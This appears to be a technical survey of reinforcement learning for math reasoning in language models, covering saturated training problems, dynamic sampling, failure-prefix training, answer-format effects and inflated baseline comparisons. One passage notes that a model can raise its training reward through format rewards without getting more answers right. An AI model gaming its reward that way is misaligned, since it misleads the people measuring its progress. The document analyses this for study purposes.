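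The collapse rate counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together, which is its main weakness for studying saturation. He and colleagues found rates above 45% on both their easiest and their hardest problems, and a minimum of about 30% on problems in between. They also found a higher rate for the 14B model (36%) than for the 7B model (15%), and suggest that a model much stronger than a task requires may produce more all-correct groups. A rate of 36% could therefore mean that a model is either too weak or too strong for its training problems.

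Average reward helps only in extreme cases. If 66% of groups are unanimous and the average reward is 0.95, most of the unanimous groups must be correct. But if the average is 0.5 and every group is unanimous, the model solves half the problems on every attempt and fails the other half on every attempt. A run with ideal, evenly split groups would also average 0.5.

Verma recommends logging the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, which distinguishes saturation from problems that are too hard for the model. In a saturated run, the all-correct share rises toward 1 while the all-wrong share stays low. He and colleagues found that 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so on those problems excessive difficulty was a bigger obstacle than saturation.

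The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Verma's first suggestion for unanimous groups is partial credit, so that a nearly correct answer scores higher than a wild guess. This can give eight wrong answers different scores, but eight correct answers would still all receive full credit.

### Dynamic sampling

The standard remedy is to discard unanimous groups and replace them. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, introduced this under the name dynamic sampling. At each step the system does the following:

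1. It draws a batch of problems and generates 16 rollouts for each.
2. It discards every group in which all or none of the rollouts are correct.
3. It adds the remaining groups to a buffer, and draws more problems if the buffer is not yet full.
4. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

The ByteDance team noticed that the number of all-correct groups kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer useful problems and the updates became noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful problems in each batch constant. When the team added it to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, after several other changes, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. They tried only one order of additions, so the gain might have been different without the other changes.

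The method became a common starting point. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, builds on it by increasing the advantage of correct rollouts on problems the model seldom solves. This does not help with problems the model nearly always solves.

Dynamic sampling avoids wasted updates but still wastes rollouts, because the system has to generate a group before it can check whether all the rewards are the same. For a 7-billion-parameter model, measurements by He and colleagues showed that it required 1.8 times as much rollout generation as ordinary GRPO. The ByteDance team found that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest rollouts determine generation time. Both results come from problems hard enough to leave many groups with mixed rewards.

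The number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group rises sharply when the problems are nearly solved. The system must generate 1/(1 − u) groups on average, where u is the chance that a group is unanimous. With eight rollouts per group, that is about 3 groups at a solve rate of 0.95 and 13 at 0.99. Larger groups do not help, because at a solve rate of 0.99 only one rollout in 100 fails on average, whatever the group size. One mixed group then takes about 104 rollouts with groups of eight and 108 with groups of 16.

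*DAPO* uses 512 problems per batch. If every problem in GSM8K had a solve rate of 0.99, filling one batch would take about 3,400 groups, or nearly half of the training split. At 0.999, it would take about 32,000 groups, or more than four passes through the split.

Discarding groups also cannot add information that the dataset lacks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the system discards most groups from nearly solved problems, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. If few of those remain, the same ones will fill batch after batch, and the model may begin to memorize them.

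Some evidence suggests that dynamic sampling can hurt late in training. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove correct responses and leave only inferior ones for comparison. That does not fit the published method, which keeps or discards whole groups of responses, so the cause is unclear.

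The filter can also hide saturation from anyone watching the run. Every group that passes it contains at least one failure, so with eight rollouts per group, the average reward after filtering cannot exceed 0.875. If the true solve rate were 0.99, the filtered average would be about 0.87, and the model would appear to fail about one time in eight. The share of all-correct groups therefore has to be measured before filtering.

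Dynamic sampling cannot make failures more frequent. Kim and colleagues argue that failures on saturated problems still occur, but rarely. They got further gains by starting rollouts partway through a wrong solution, where the model fails much more often.

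## What happens when a model trains on problems it already solves

Several teams have tested whether the rare failures on saturated problems are still worth training on. Their experiments keep the initial model fixed and vary the problems it trains on, or the point in a solution where it starts generating.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions from its much larger R1 model. They ran it 128 times on each of MATH's 7,500 training problems, and it was right 82.6% of the time. It solved 2,455 problems on every attempt, another 2,147 on 121 to 127 attempts, and the remaining 2,898 on 120 or fewer.

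The team then trained separate copies of the model on different selections of problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They averaged each copy's accuracy over five tests, ranging in difficulty from MATH-500 to a 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament.

| Training problems | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.6% |
| All of MATH | 7,500 | 40.9% |
| Saturated part of MATH (121–127 of 128 correct) | 2,147 | 40.7% |
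| Unsaturated part of MATH (0–120 of 128 correct) | 2,898 | 41.7% |
| Medium problems from a harder collection (about half correct) | 2,147 | 44.0% |
| Saturated part, starting from failure prefixes | 2,147 | 44.5% |
| Failure prefixes plus the unsaturated part | about 5,000 | 42.3% |

Ordinary training on the saturated part produced a gain of only 0.1 points, even though it had some signal. At the measured solve rates, between 12% and 59% of the groups of 16 should contain at least one failure, depending on the problem.

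The failure prefixes come from the same 2,147 problems. For each problem, the team took a wrong rollout and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each cut 32 times and kept the cut where its success rate was closest to 50%. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a prefix might end just after a line that doubles April's sales instead of halving them. The model then has to correct the mistake to reach the right answer. This is the opposite of AdaBack, which makes hard problems easier by revealing part of a correct solution.

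The two runs on saturated problems used the same model and the same problems, but one gained 0.1 points and the other 3.9. Prior exposure to the problems was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The model could still learn from these problems once it failed often enough, whatever had made them easy.

The gain does not depend much on exactly where the wrong rollouts are cut. Choosing prefixes with a success rate near 25% or 75% gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, and cutting every wrong rollout in half gave 44.3%. The results also don't show that prefixes beat medium problems, because the run on medium problems reached 44.4% when the team raised its length limit from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens.

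However, the two kinds of training seem to teach different things. The team gave each model the first 30% of a wrong solution to a MATH-500 problem. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the untrained model, 16.9 for the model trained on medium problems, and only 6.5 for the model trained on failure prefixes. But the first 30% of a correct solution also helped the prefix-trained model less, raising its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the untrained model. The prefix-trained model had apparently learned to rely less on what was already written.

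Saturation does not fully explain why training on all of MATH did so little. The average solve rate on the 2,898 unsaturated problems works out to between 56% and 59%, which should produce many groups with both correct and incorrect answers, yet training on those problems alone added only 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of them became saturated early in the run. The average could also come from a mix of nearly solved and nearly impossible problems, and the medium problems differed in source as well as difficulty.

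The prefix run stalled too. Its test average peaked at 44.5% after 600 steps, and another 600 steps on the same prefixes brought no improvement. The team then returned to the step-600 model, collected new failures from it and trained for 600 steps on new prefixes, which raised the average to 45.0%. A half-point gain is weak evidence without repeated runs, but it suggests that the model could still improve after the first set of prefixes stopped helping.

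These results come from one small model and cover only mathematics. Finding rare failures also takes many tokens. The 128 rollouts per problem used 3.32 billion, and choosing the cuts used another 1.94 billion. Stopping sampling once a failure appears and testing fewer cuts reduces the total to about 0.75 billion.

### Problems solved eight times out of eight

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only the MATH problems that the model solved in all eight rollouts, about 4,300 in total. They trained two Qwen3 models on these problems for two passes and tested the trained models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general reasoning and instruction following. They did not use Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long exploratory reasoning before answering.

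Their most successful change was to put deliberate failures into each group of eight rollouts. Six rollouts were ordinary. For the other two, the prompt told the model to solve the problem as a student with one subtle misconception and to end with a wrong answer. If the six ordinary rollouts are correct, the group has the same mix of rewards as the earlier example of Natalia's clips, so the advantages are no longer zero.

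| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Extra score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Three zero rewards with no rollouts behind them | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Correct reasoning with the final answer replaced | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Two deliberately wrong rollouts | 31.53 | 41.22 |

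For the smaller model, the gain from training with deliberately wrong rollouts is larger than the variation between runs. Over three random seeds each, ordinary GRPO averaged 29.38 (standard deviation 0.41) and the version with wrong rollouts averaged 32.04 (standard deviation 0.60). The 4B results were not repeated across seeds.

The less successful variants help explain what a failed rollout contributes to training. Adding three zeros to the list of rewards lowers the group's average, so every correct rollout gets a positive advantage, but it gives the model no mistake to avoid. This helped the 1.7B model but hurt the 4B model, which did worse than with ordinary GRPO at all five settings the team tried for the number of zeros.

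Replacing the final answer of a correct rollout with a wrong one was even worse, and the 4B model finished below its untrained score. The update makes a whole chain of sound reasoning less probable because the final number is wrong. Restoring a nonzero advantage therefore helps only if the wrong rollouts contain reasoning the model should avoid.

Deliberate failures also helped when only part of the training set was saturated. With 40% saturated problems, they raised the 4B model's average from 37.97 to 39.78. The gain was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 24.97 with ordinary training to 25.63, and the MATH-500 score was slightly lower.

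### Why ordinary training doubled an AIME score

Ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's AIME scores even on training problems the model had already solved eight times out of eight, which seems to contradict the idea that the training signal vanishes on such problems. Accuracy rose from 13.13% to 27.40% on the 2025 AIME and from 19.58% to 31.98% on the 2024 AIME. The eight-test average improved only because of these two tests, since scores on the other six fell slightly on average. The largest fall was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 38.89% to 31.31%.

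Part of the answer is that the filter lets through problems the model sometimes fails. A problem with a solve rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of passing an eight-rollout test, and a 57% chance of producing at least one failure in another eight rollouts. Even if every selected problem had a solve rate of 0.98, about 15% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. Over two passes through 4,300 problems, about 1,300 groups would provide a training signal.

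The starting score may also be misleadingly low. Yang and colleagues measured 22.08% on the 2025 AIME at step 0 of a separate run, in which they kept adding newly saturated problems to the training set. They don't name the model for that run, but it was probably the 4B one, since the 1.7B model scored only 9.06% before training. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 21.5% for the same 4B model with thinking off in *Too Correct to Learn*. After ordinary GRPO on all of MATH, the model scored 26.6%, close to the 27.40% in the other experiment. If the true starting point was about 22%, easy problems added roughly 5 points rather than 14.

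Qwen3's thinking mode is a plausible source of the 5-point gain on the AIME. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the untrained 4B model scored 42.1% on the 2025 AIME with thinking on, so it could already solve many problems that it missed with thinking off. Training may therefore have brought out an ability the model already had.

The smaller model's results support this more clearly. After ordinary GRPO on all of MATH with thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B came close to the untrained model's thinking-mode score on all five tests. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it rose from 11.7% to 22.8%, compared with 24.9% for thinking mode. This shows that training on easier problems can improve AIME scores. However, MATH was far from saturated for this model, which started at 70.2%, so the result doesn't show that training only on problems it already reliably solves would be enough.

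Fewer careless errors could also help, because small slips matter more in long solutions. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability. If it solves 98% of five-step problems, it would solve about 67% of hundred-step ones. Cutting its failure rate on the short problems from 2% to 1% would raise its accuracy on the long ones to about 82%. The real effect would be smaller, because AIME problems also require ideas that careful arithmetic doesn't supply.

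Chance is harder to rule out. Yang and colleagues' other 4B runs on the same saturated problems had final scores between 3.65% and about 26% on the 2025 AIME, except for one at 27.19%. Ordinary GRPO happened to score highest of all.

Results with Mixed-CUTS, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed for saturated data, are even less stable. It generates half of each group by choosing uniformly at random among the model's most probable next tokens. Liang and colleagues reported 41.7% on the 2025 AIME for the 4B model, while Yang and colleagues got 10.73% when they used the method on their saturated problems. The two teams used different training sets and measured different starting scores, but a 31-point gap is still a good reason not to rely on a single AIME result.

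### One problem for 2,000 steps

In the most extreme experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem. They copied it 128 times to fill a batch and generated eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 attempts in every step.

In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant of proportionality is 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7 miles per hour.

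The problem's reference answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong; the correct answer is 12.7. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The model could therefore already solve the problem, but its reward started low because its correct answers didn't match the reference. Training with the corrected answer gave almost the same test results.

When the model trained only on the sail problem, its reward came close to the maximum before step 100, but its average accuracy on six math tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it trained on a different problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on the sail problem raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 72.8% at the checkpoint with the best six-test average. Training on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, raised it to 73.6%.

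Most of the early rise has to do with answer format, but the late gains do not. At step 60, 97.4% of the model's MATH-500 answers were in the required box, and its accuracy was 69.8%. By step 1,860, the boxed share had fallen to 94.2%, but accuracy had risen to 74.0%. That gain in accuracy amounts to 21 problems out of 500, and the team reports the best checkpoints of a long run, which makes late gains look somewhat larger than they are. The 9.9-point rise is harder to dismiss.

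Wang and colleagues explain that training continued after the problem was solved because of an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied. This causes occasional mistakes, so training accuracy stays between 99% and 100%. At 99.5%, for example, about five of the 1,024 attempts in each step fail. A model training on an ordinary dataset might attempt the same problem only eight times per pass through the data and go many passes without a failure.

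When the team removed the entropy term, test accuracy improved little after step 150, about when the reward saturated. The experiment therefore agrees with the formula for the vanishing signal, since the gains continued with a steady supply of failures and mostly stopped without them.

It is less clear what the model learns from the same sail problem after hundreds of thousands of attempts. Wang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem limits exploration, because a new way of writing solutions loses reward if it stops the model from solving the problem correctly. By the end of training, the model's answers to the sail problem were correct calculations surrounded by multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

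Training on the sail problem improved every MATH-500 subject, but transfer was narrower for logic puzzles. When *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with them, training on a single puzzle improved performance on others of its type and did little for different types. The paper interprets this as the model making better use of abilities it already had. That interpretation also fits the math results, since one problem about a sail could hardly have taught the model number theory.

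Test scores can also stall while the training reward still has room to rise, so the reward is a poor guide to when test gains end. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model through 20 passes over MATH. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, but its MATH-500 accuracy stayed at about 72%. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems, test accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, although the training reward had not saturated after 2,000.

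### Solved by which model, and within what length

These experiments use small models, for which harder public problems are easy to find, but large models have fewer left. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 problems from four public math collections and ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight times on each. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, only 12.2% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% of the problems and solved the remaining 81% or so every time. About 88% of the pooled problems therefore gave no training signal, mostly because they were too easy.

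The team trained the model on several sets of problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens and averaged its accuracy over eight math tests.

| Training problems | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | |
| Full collection | 62.3% | +1.1 |
| Only problems with mixed results and a correct answer within the limit | 67.0% | +5.8 |
| New problems that a stronger model wrote directly from hard ones | 66.8% | +5.6 |
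| New problems from MagicBeanStalk | 69.8% | +8.6 |

The full collection includes all the filtered problems, so the 4.7-point difference comes from the other problems in it. At the measured rate, a batch of 32 problems from the full collection contains about four with mixed results. A flat curve on the full collection therefore reflects the makeup of the batches more than how much gpt-oss-120b can still learn.

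MagicBeanStalk also uses problems the model never solves. Strong models from several companies solve a hard problem and split it into easier subproblems, then split those again, up to three levels deep. They write harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combine these step by step into a new problem that needs the same kinds of reasoning as the original. Lu and colleagues keep the new problem only if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct answer ends within the length limit.

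The method produced at least one usable problem from 74.7% of about 1,250 hard ones, compared with 43.8% for writing variations directly. Some of the new problems probably have wrong reference answers, since three strong models all rejected the answer for 8% of a sample. The gain also depends on the stronger models, which select the problems gpt-oss-120b trains on.

Whether a problem is too easy or too hard also depends on the model and the token limit. Lu and colleagues took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time, and tested both GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b on them. Switching models moved 32.3% of the problems between the categories of never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. With gpt-oss-120b alone, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, because the model could solve many of them but had run out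 of tokens. A dataset that is saturated at 64,000 tokens may therefore still produce failures at 16,000.

Those failures do not all teach mathematics, because a model can also improve by learning to finish sooner. After training at 16,000 tokens, Lu and colleagues tested the models again with higher limits:

| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
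| Filtered from the collection | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

Training on the filtered problems raised the model's score by 5.8 points at the training limit of 16,000 tokens but lowered it by 3.9 at twice that limit. Much of what the model learned from them was probably how to fit its answers into the shorter limit. The gain from MagicBeanStalk shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5 when the limit doubled, though it stayed at about 11 on a much harder set of 47 competition problems. Raising the untrained model's limit from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens added 11.2 points on the eight tests, more than any of the training sets did.

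## How much of the early rise is learning the answer format

A model can score low because of the test conditions, such as a tight token limit, rather than a lack of ability. In the first steps of training, much of the improvement often comes from adapting to these conditions, mainly by writing the answer where the checking program reads it.

### Right answers that score zero

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a GSM8K problem about Billy's DVDs. Their grading program accepts an answer only inside answer tags or a box. Before training, a small Qwen model worked out the right answer, 7, but left out the tags and scored 0. After training, it did essentially the same arithmetic, put the 7 in tags and scored 1.

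The chat template can lower scores even more. This is the fixed text around a question that marks who is speaking and often says how to present the answer. Instruct models are trained with a template, but a base model may not have been, and it may continue the unfamiliar text instead of solving the problem. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The model scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with this template and 69.0% with only the question.

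A rollout also earns 0 if it reaches the token limit before the final answer, however good the reasoning is up to that point.

### Why the reward jumps and then stops

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a problem and five reach the right answer, but only two of the five use the tags. The average reward is 0.25. Those two rollouts have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58, including the three that are right but untagged. Those three differ from the two rewarded rollouts only in lacking tags, so the update strongly favors tags.

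The same holds for the other problems in the batch. The updates that correct missing tags add up because the error is the same on every problem, whereas arithmetic errors vary. Once every rollout has tags, the reward on this problem is 0.625, and it can rise further only if the model gets the answer right more often. On an easier problem, where all eight rollouts reach the right answer, adding the tags raises the reward from 0.25 to 1. All eight rollouts then receive the same reward, so the problem no longer provides a training signal. A run on an easy dataset can therefore saturate within a few steps even if its starting reward was low.

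In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to any rollout whose answer had a valid mathematical format, whether or not it was correct. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with the ordinary one, and about 85% of the total improvement came in those steps. At 128 problems per step, the model had by then trained on 1,920 problems, about a quarter of MATH's training split. After that, the format-only run barely improved.

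The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and a 2023 set from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
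| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra math training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The share of the early rise that comes from learning the answer format varies a lot between models. Mathstral scored 51.4% on MATH-500 before training, 52.0% after training with the format reward, and 61.8% after training with the correctness reward. The averages are rough, because one AIME problem changes them by 1.1 points.

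A model may learn more from the format reward than where to put the answer, since it also has to finish its solution to earn the reward. When Xin and colleagues added a term that favored answers of about half the maximum length, Mathstral's average rose to 31.8%, close to the result with correctness rewards. Some of the remaining improvement may therefore come from better control of length, though longer answers can also contain more reasoning.

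*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident in its own answers. RENT generally outperformed a reward for correct formatting alone. But the paper acknowledges that RENT would have no advantage on an extremely easy benchmark, where a model needs only the right format to get a near-perfect score. On such a benchmark, a new method can tie with a format-only reward even if it would teach better reasoning on harder problems.

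Some training setups reward format separately. Amani and colleagues, for example, gave 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer. Verma warns that a model can raise its training reward this way without getting any more problems right. The suggested remedy is to multiply the format score by the correctness score instead of adding them, so that a well-formatted wrong answer gets almost no reward.

### Splitting a gain into format and the rest

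Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the training reward, counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. For lenient accuracy, they looked for a boxed answer, then a tagged one, and otherwise for a match with the final number, so a correct answer counted even without tags. They also recorded the share of answers in the required format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by this share.

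One of their longer runs, with 2,000 further training steps, gave these results:

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems. Before training, the model answered 36 problems correctly but got credit for only 6, because the other 30 answers were in the wrong format. After training, it answered 49 correctly and got credit for all of them. Of the 43 problems it gained under strict scoring, 30 came from correct formatting and 13 from additional correct answers, so format accounts for about 70% of the gain.

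The 30 recovered answers have practical value, because any software that reads the model's output needs to find the answer. They are not evidence of better reasoning, since the model could already reach that many right answers. The other 13 problems might reflect better reasoning, but that is few out of 120, and some could have other causes. Lenient grading still gives 0 to an answer cut short by the token limit, and it cannot correct for a template that makes the model reason badly, so the split isolates only one of the three kinds of lost marks.

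In a shorter run on GSM8K, strict accuracy rose by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening in the model's internal activity patterns happened in the first 50 steps. The strengthened patterns were mostly associated with arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off formulas.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the team added them to the untrained model's activity while it was answering. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that a short reinforcement learning run had achieved. Lenient accuracy changed much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%, within the margin of error.

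The training schedule partly caused the plateau after the early jump, because it reduced the size of the updates as the run went on. When the team continued training with constant-size updates, strict accuracy began to rise again. A flat curve after the model has learned the format therefore does not prove that it has nothing left to learn.

### The same model without the template

Wu and colleagues measured how much the chat template lowers a model's starting score. They tested each model on MATH-500 with and without its official template, using both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling. For sampling, they drew 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results. The token limit was 4,096 in all four settings.

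| Model | No template, greedy | No template, sampled | Template, greedy | Template, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 68.5% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |

The template lowers scores by 20 to 28 points for the two base models and by less than 2 points for the Qwen instruct models. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters much less.

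When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its apparent gains largely returned it to 72.2%, the score it had reached without the template before any training. They interpret this as recall of leaked problems, but the match alone doesn't establish that, because a model that could solve the problems would recover the same score. They tested for memorization separately.

Training with correct rewards can raise a model above its score without the template. Wang and colleagues raised the same model from 51.0% to 81.0% by training on 1,209 problems. About 21 of those 30 points match what the model gains from removing the template, and about 9 are additional improvement.

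Liu and colleagues showed that the size of the gain depends strongly on the template. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three templates and four sets of questions. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% on five math tests with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's own template and 33.1% with the bare question. After training on a suitable set of questions, it scored around 40% with all three, a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points depending on how much the template had lowered the starting score. They conclude that the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and they advise caution about claims of huge gains.

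Very easy questions can be enough for this rebuilding. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K gave the best final result, although the tests were much harder. With the R1 template, which fits the model worse, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower plateau. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the models do best with no template.

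Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect in a base model and its instruct version. Training on the 1,209 problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, but raised the instruct version only from 73.4% to 75.6%. The instruct version had also received more training in mathematics, so format does not explain all of the difference in gains. The two models finished only 2 points apart, so nearly all of that difference comes from their starting scores.

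The wording of a prompt can greatly affect performance for no obvious reason. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training.

### Published gains and their starting scores

In a 2025 audit, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the untrained models' scores in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models against Qwen's official results or *Sober Reasoning*, a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported starting scores so low that the size of the real improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had in a proper evaluation. They list likely causes of the low starting scores, including poor extraction of answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures and token limits, and prompts without worked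 examples.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. Training with correct rewards added 28.8 points in the paper, but about half of that gain would disappear if it were measured from the higher starting score. Wang and colleagues' paper was also among the seven.

The next table has a similar correction, based on the scores Liu and colleagues measured using only the question as the prompt. It also includes Xin and colleagues' runs, which started from the same models. Every trained model in the table was rewarded for correct answers, and Wang and colleagues' final scores come from the checkpoint that scored highest on this test.

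| Training run, MATH-500 | Reported start | Untrained, bare question | After training | Reported gain | Gain over bare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards*, 7B | about 49% | 69.0% | about 78% | 29 | 9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | 51.0% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 30 | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B | 36.0% | 61.8% | 75.2% | 39 | 13 |
| Xin and colleagues, 7B | 50.8% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 24 | 6 |
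| Xin and colleagues, 1.5B | 32.4% | 61.8% | 66.8% | 34 | 5 |

Between 5 and 13 points remain, so better prompting does not account for everything.

Like the audit, this kind of comparison is weak because it changes the test conditions only for the untrained model. If better conditions raised the trained model's score by the same amount, the gain would be as large as the papers reported. The auditors could not check this directly because the papers' trained models had not been released.

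Du and colleagues did test both versions of a Qwen model, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Untrained, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

The examples helped only the untrained model, which supports the audit's reasoning. On GSM8K, they raised its score by 35 points, compared with 36 from training. On MATH-500, they raised it by only 9 points, compared with 25 from training, so training did something the examples did not. This wasn't necessarily better reasoning, because worked examples are not the best prompt for every model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 50.4% on MATH-500 with four examples and 61.8% with only the question.

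Low starting scores still appear in recent work. *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* reports a 2026 GSM8K run in which Qwen3-4B started with a reward of about 0.71 under a strict answer format, below the score Qwen's own report gives with four worked examples. After training, the model scored 76.2% on the test set with ordinary training and 77.8% with SRRL. The paper gives neither a score under lenient grading nor the share of answers with tags, so its results do not show how much of the improvement came from learning the format, or whether format errors still lowered the trained models' scores.

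## Whether the model has met the problems before

A run's starting reward depends on format and also on whether the model has already trained on the problems. Developers disclose some of this exposure, and researchers can look for more by testing what a model has memorized. Most of the evidence concerns test problems rather than training problems.

### What developers disclose

Some developers deliberately train on the benchmarks' published training splits. OpenAI included parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The included problems made up a tiny fraction of the training tokens. OpenAI held back the rest of the two sets, so GPT-4 may or may not have trained on any particular problem. OpenAI recommends treating GPT-4's GSM8K score as between that of a model new to the benchmark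 and that of a model tuned for it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta, by contrast, left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for annealing, a late phase of pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality text while the learning rate falls. This doesn't cover the rest of the pretraining data or the data Meta later used to make the instruct models, so it doesn't settle why the MATH training problems were easy for Llama 3B-Instruct.

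In a separate trial, Meta did add the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the annealing data. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K validation problems and by 6.4% on MATH ones, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely changed. A few thousand problems can help a small model a lot, even on problems it has not trained on, though some of the GSM8K gain may come from familiarity with the dataset's style. The largest model apparently had the skill already. So even when a developer confirms that a model trained on a dataset, that training may have little to do with the model's high score. The effect could be larger on the training problems, where it determines the starting reward of a reinforcement learning run, than on the validation problems.

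A developer's assurance that test problems stayed out of the training data depends on how well its filter detects them. OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for three random 50-character strings from each test problem. Like the filter for MathMix, this search can miss reworded problems. OpenAI also did not explicitly check the data used later to train the model on human feedback.

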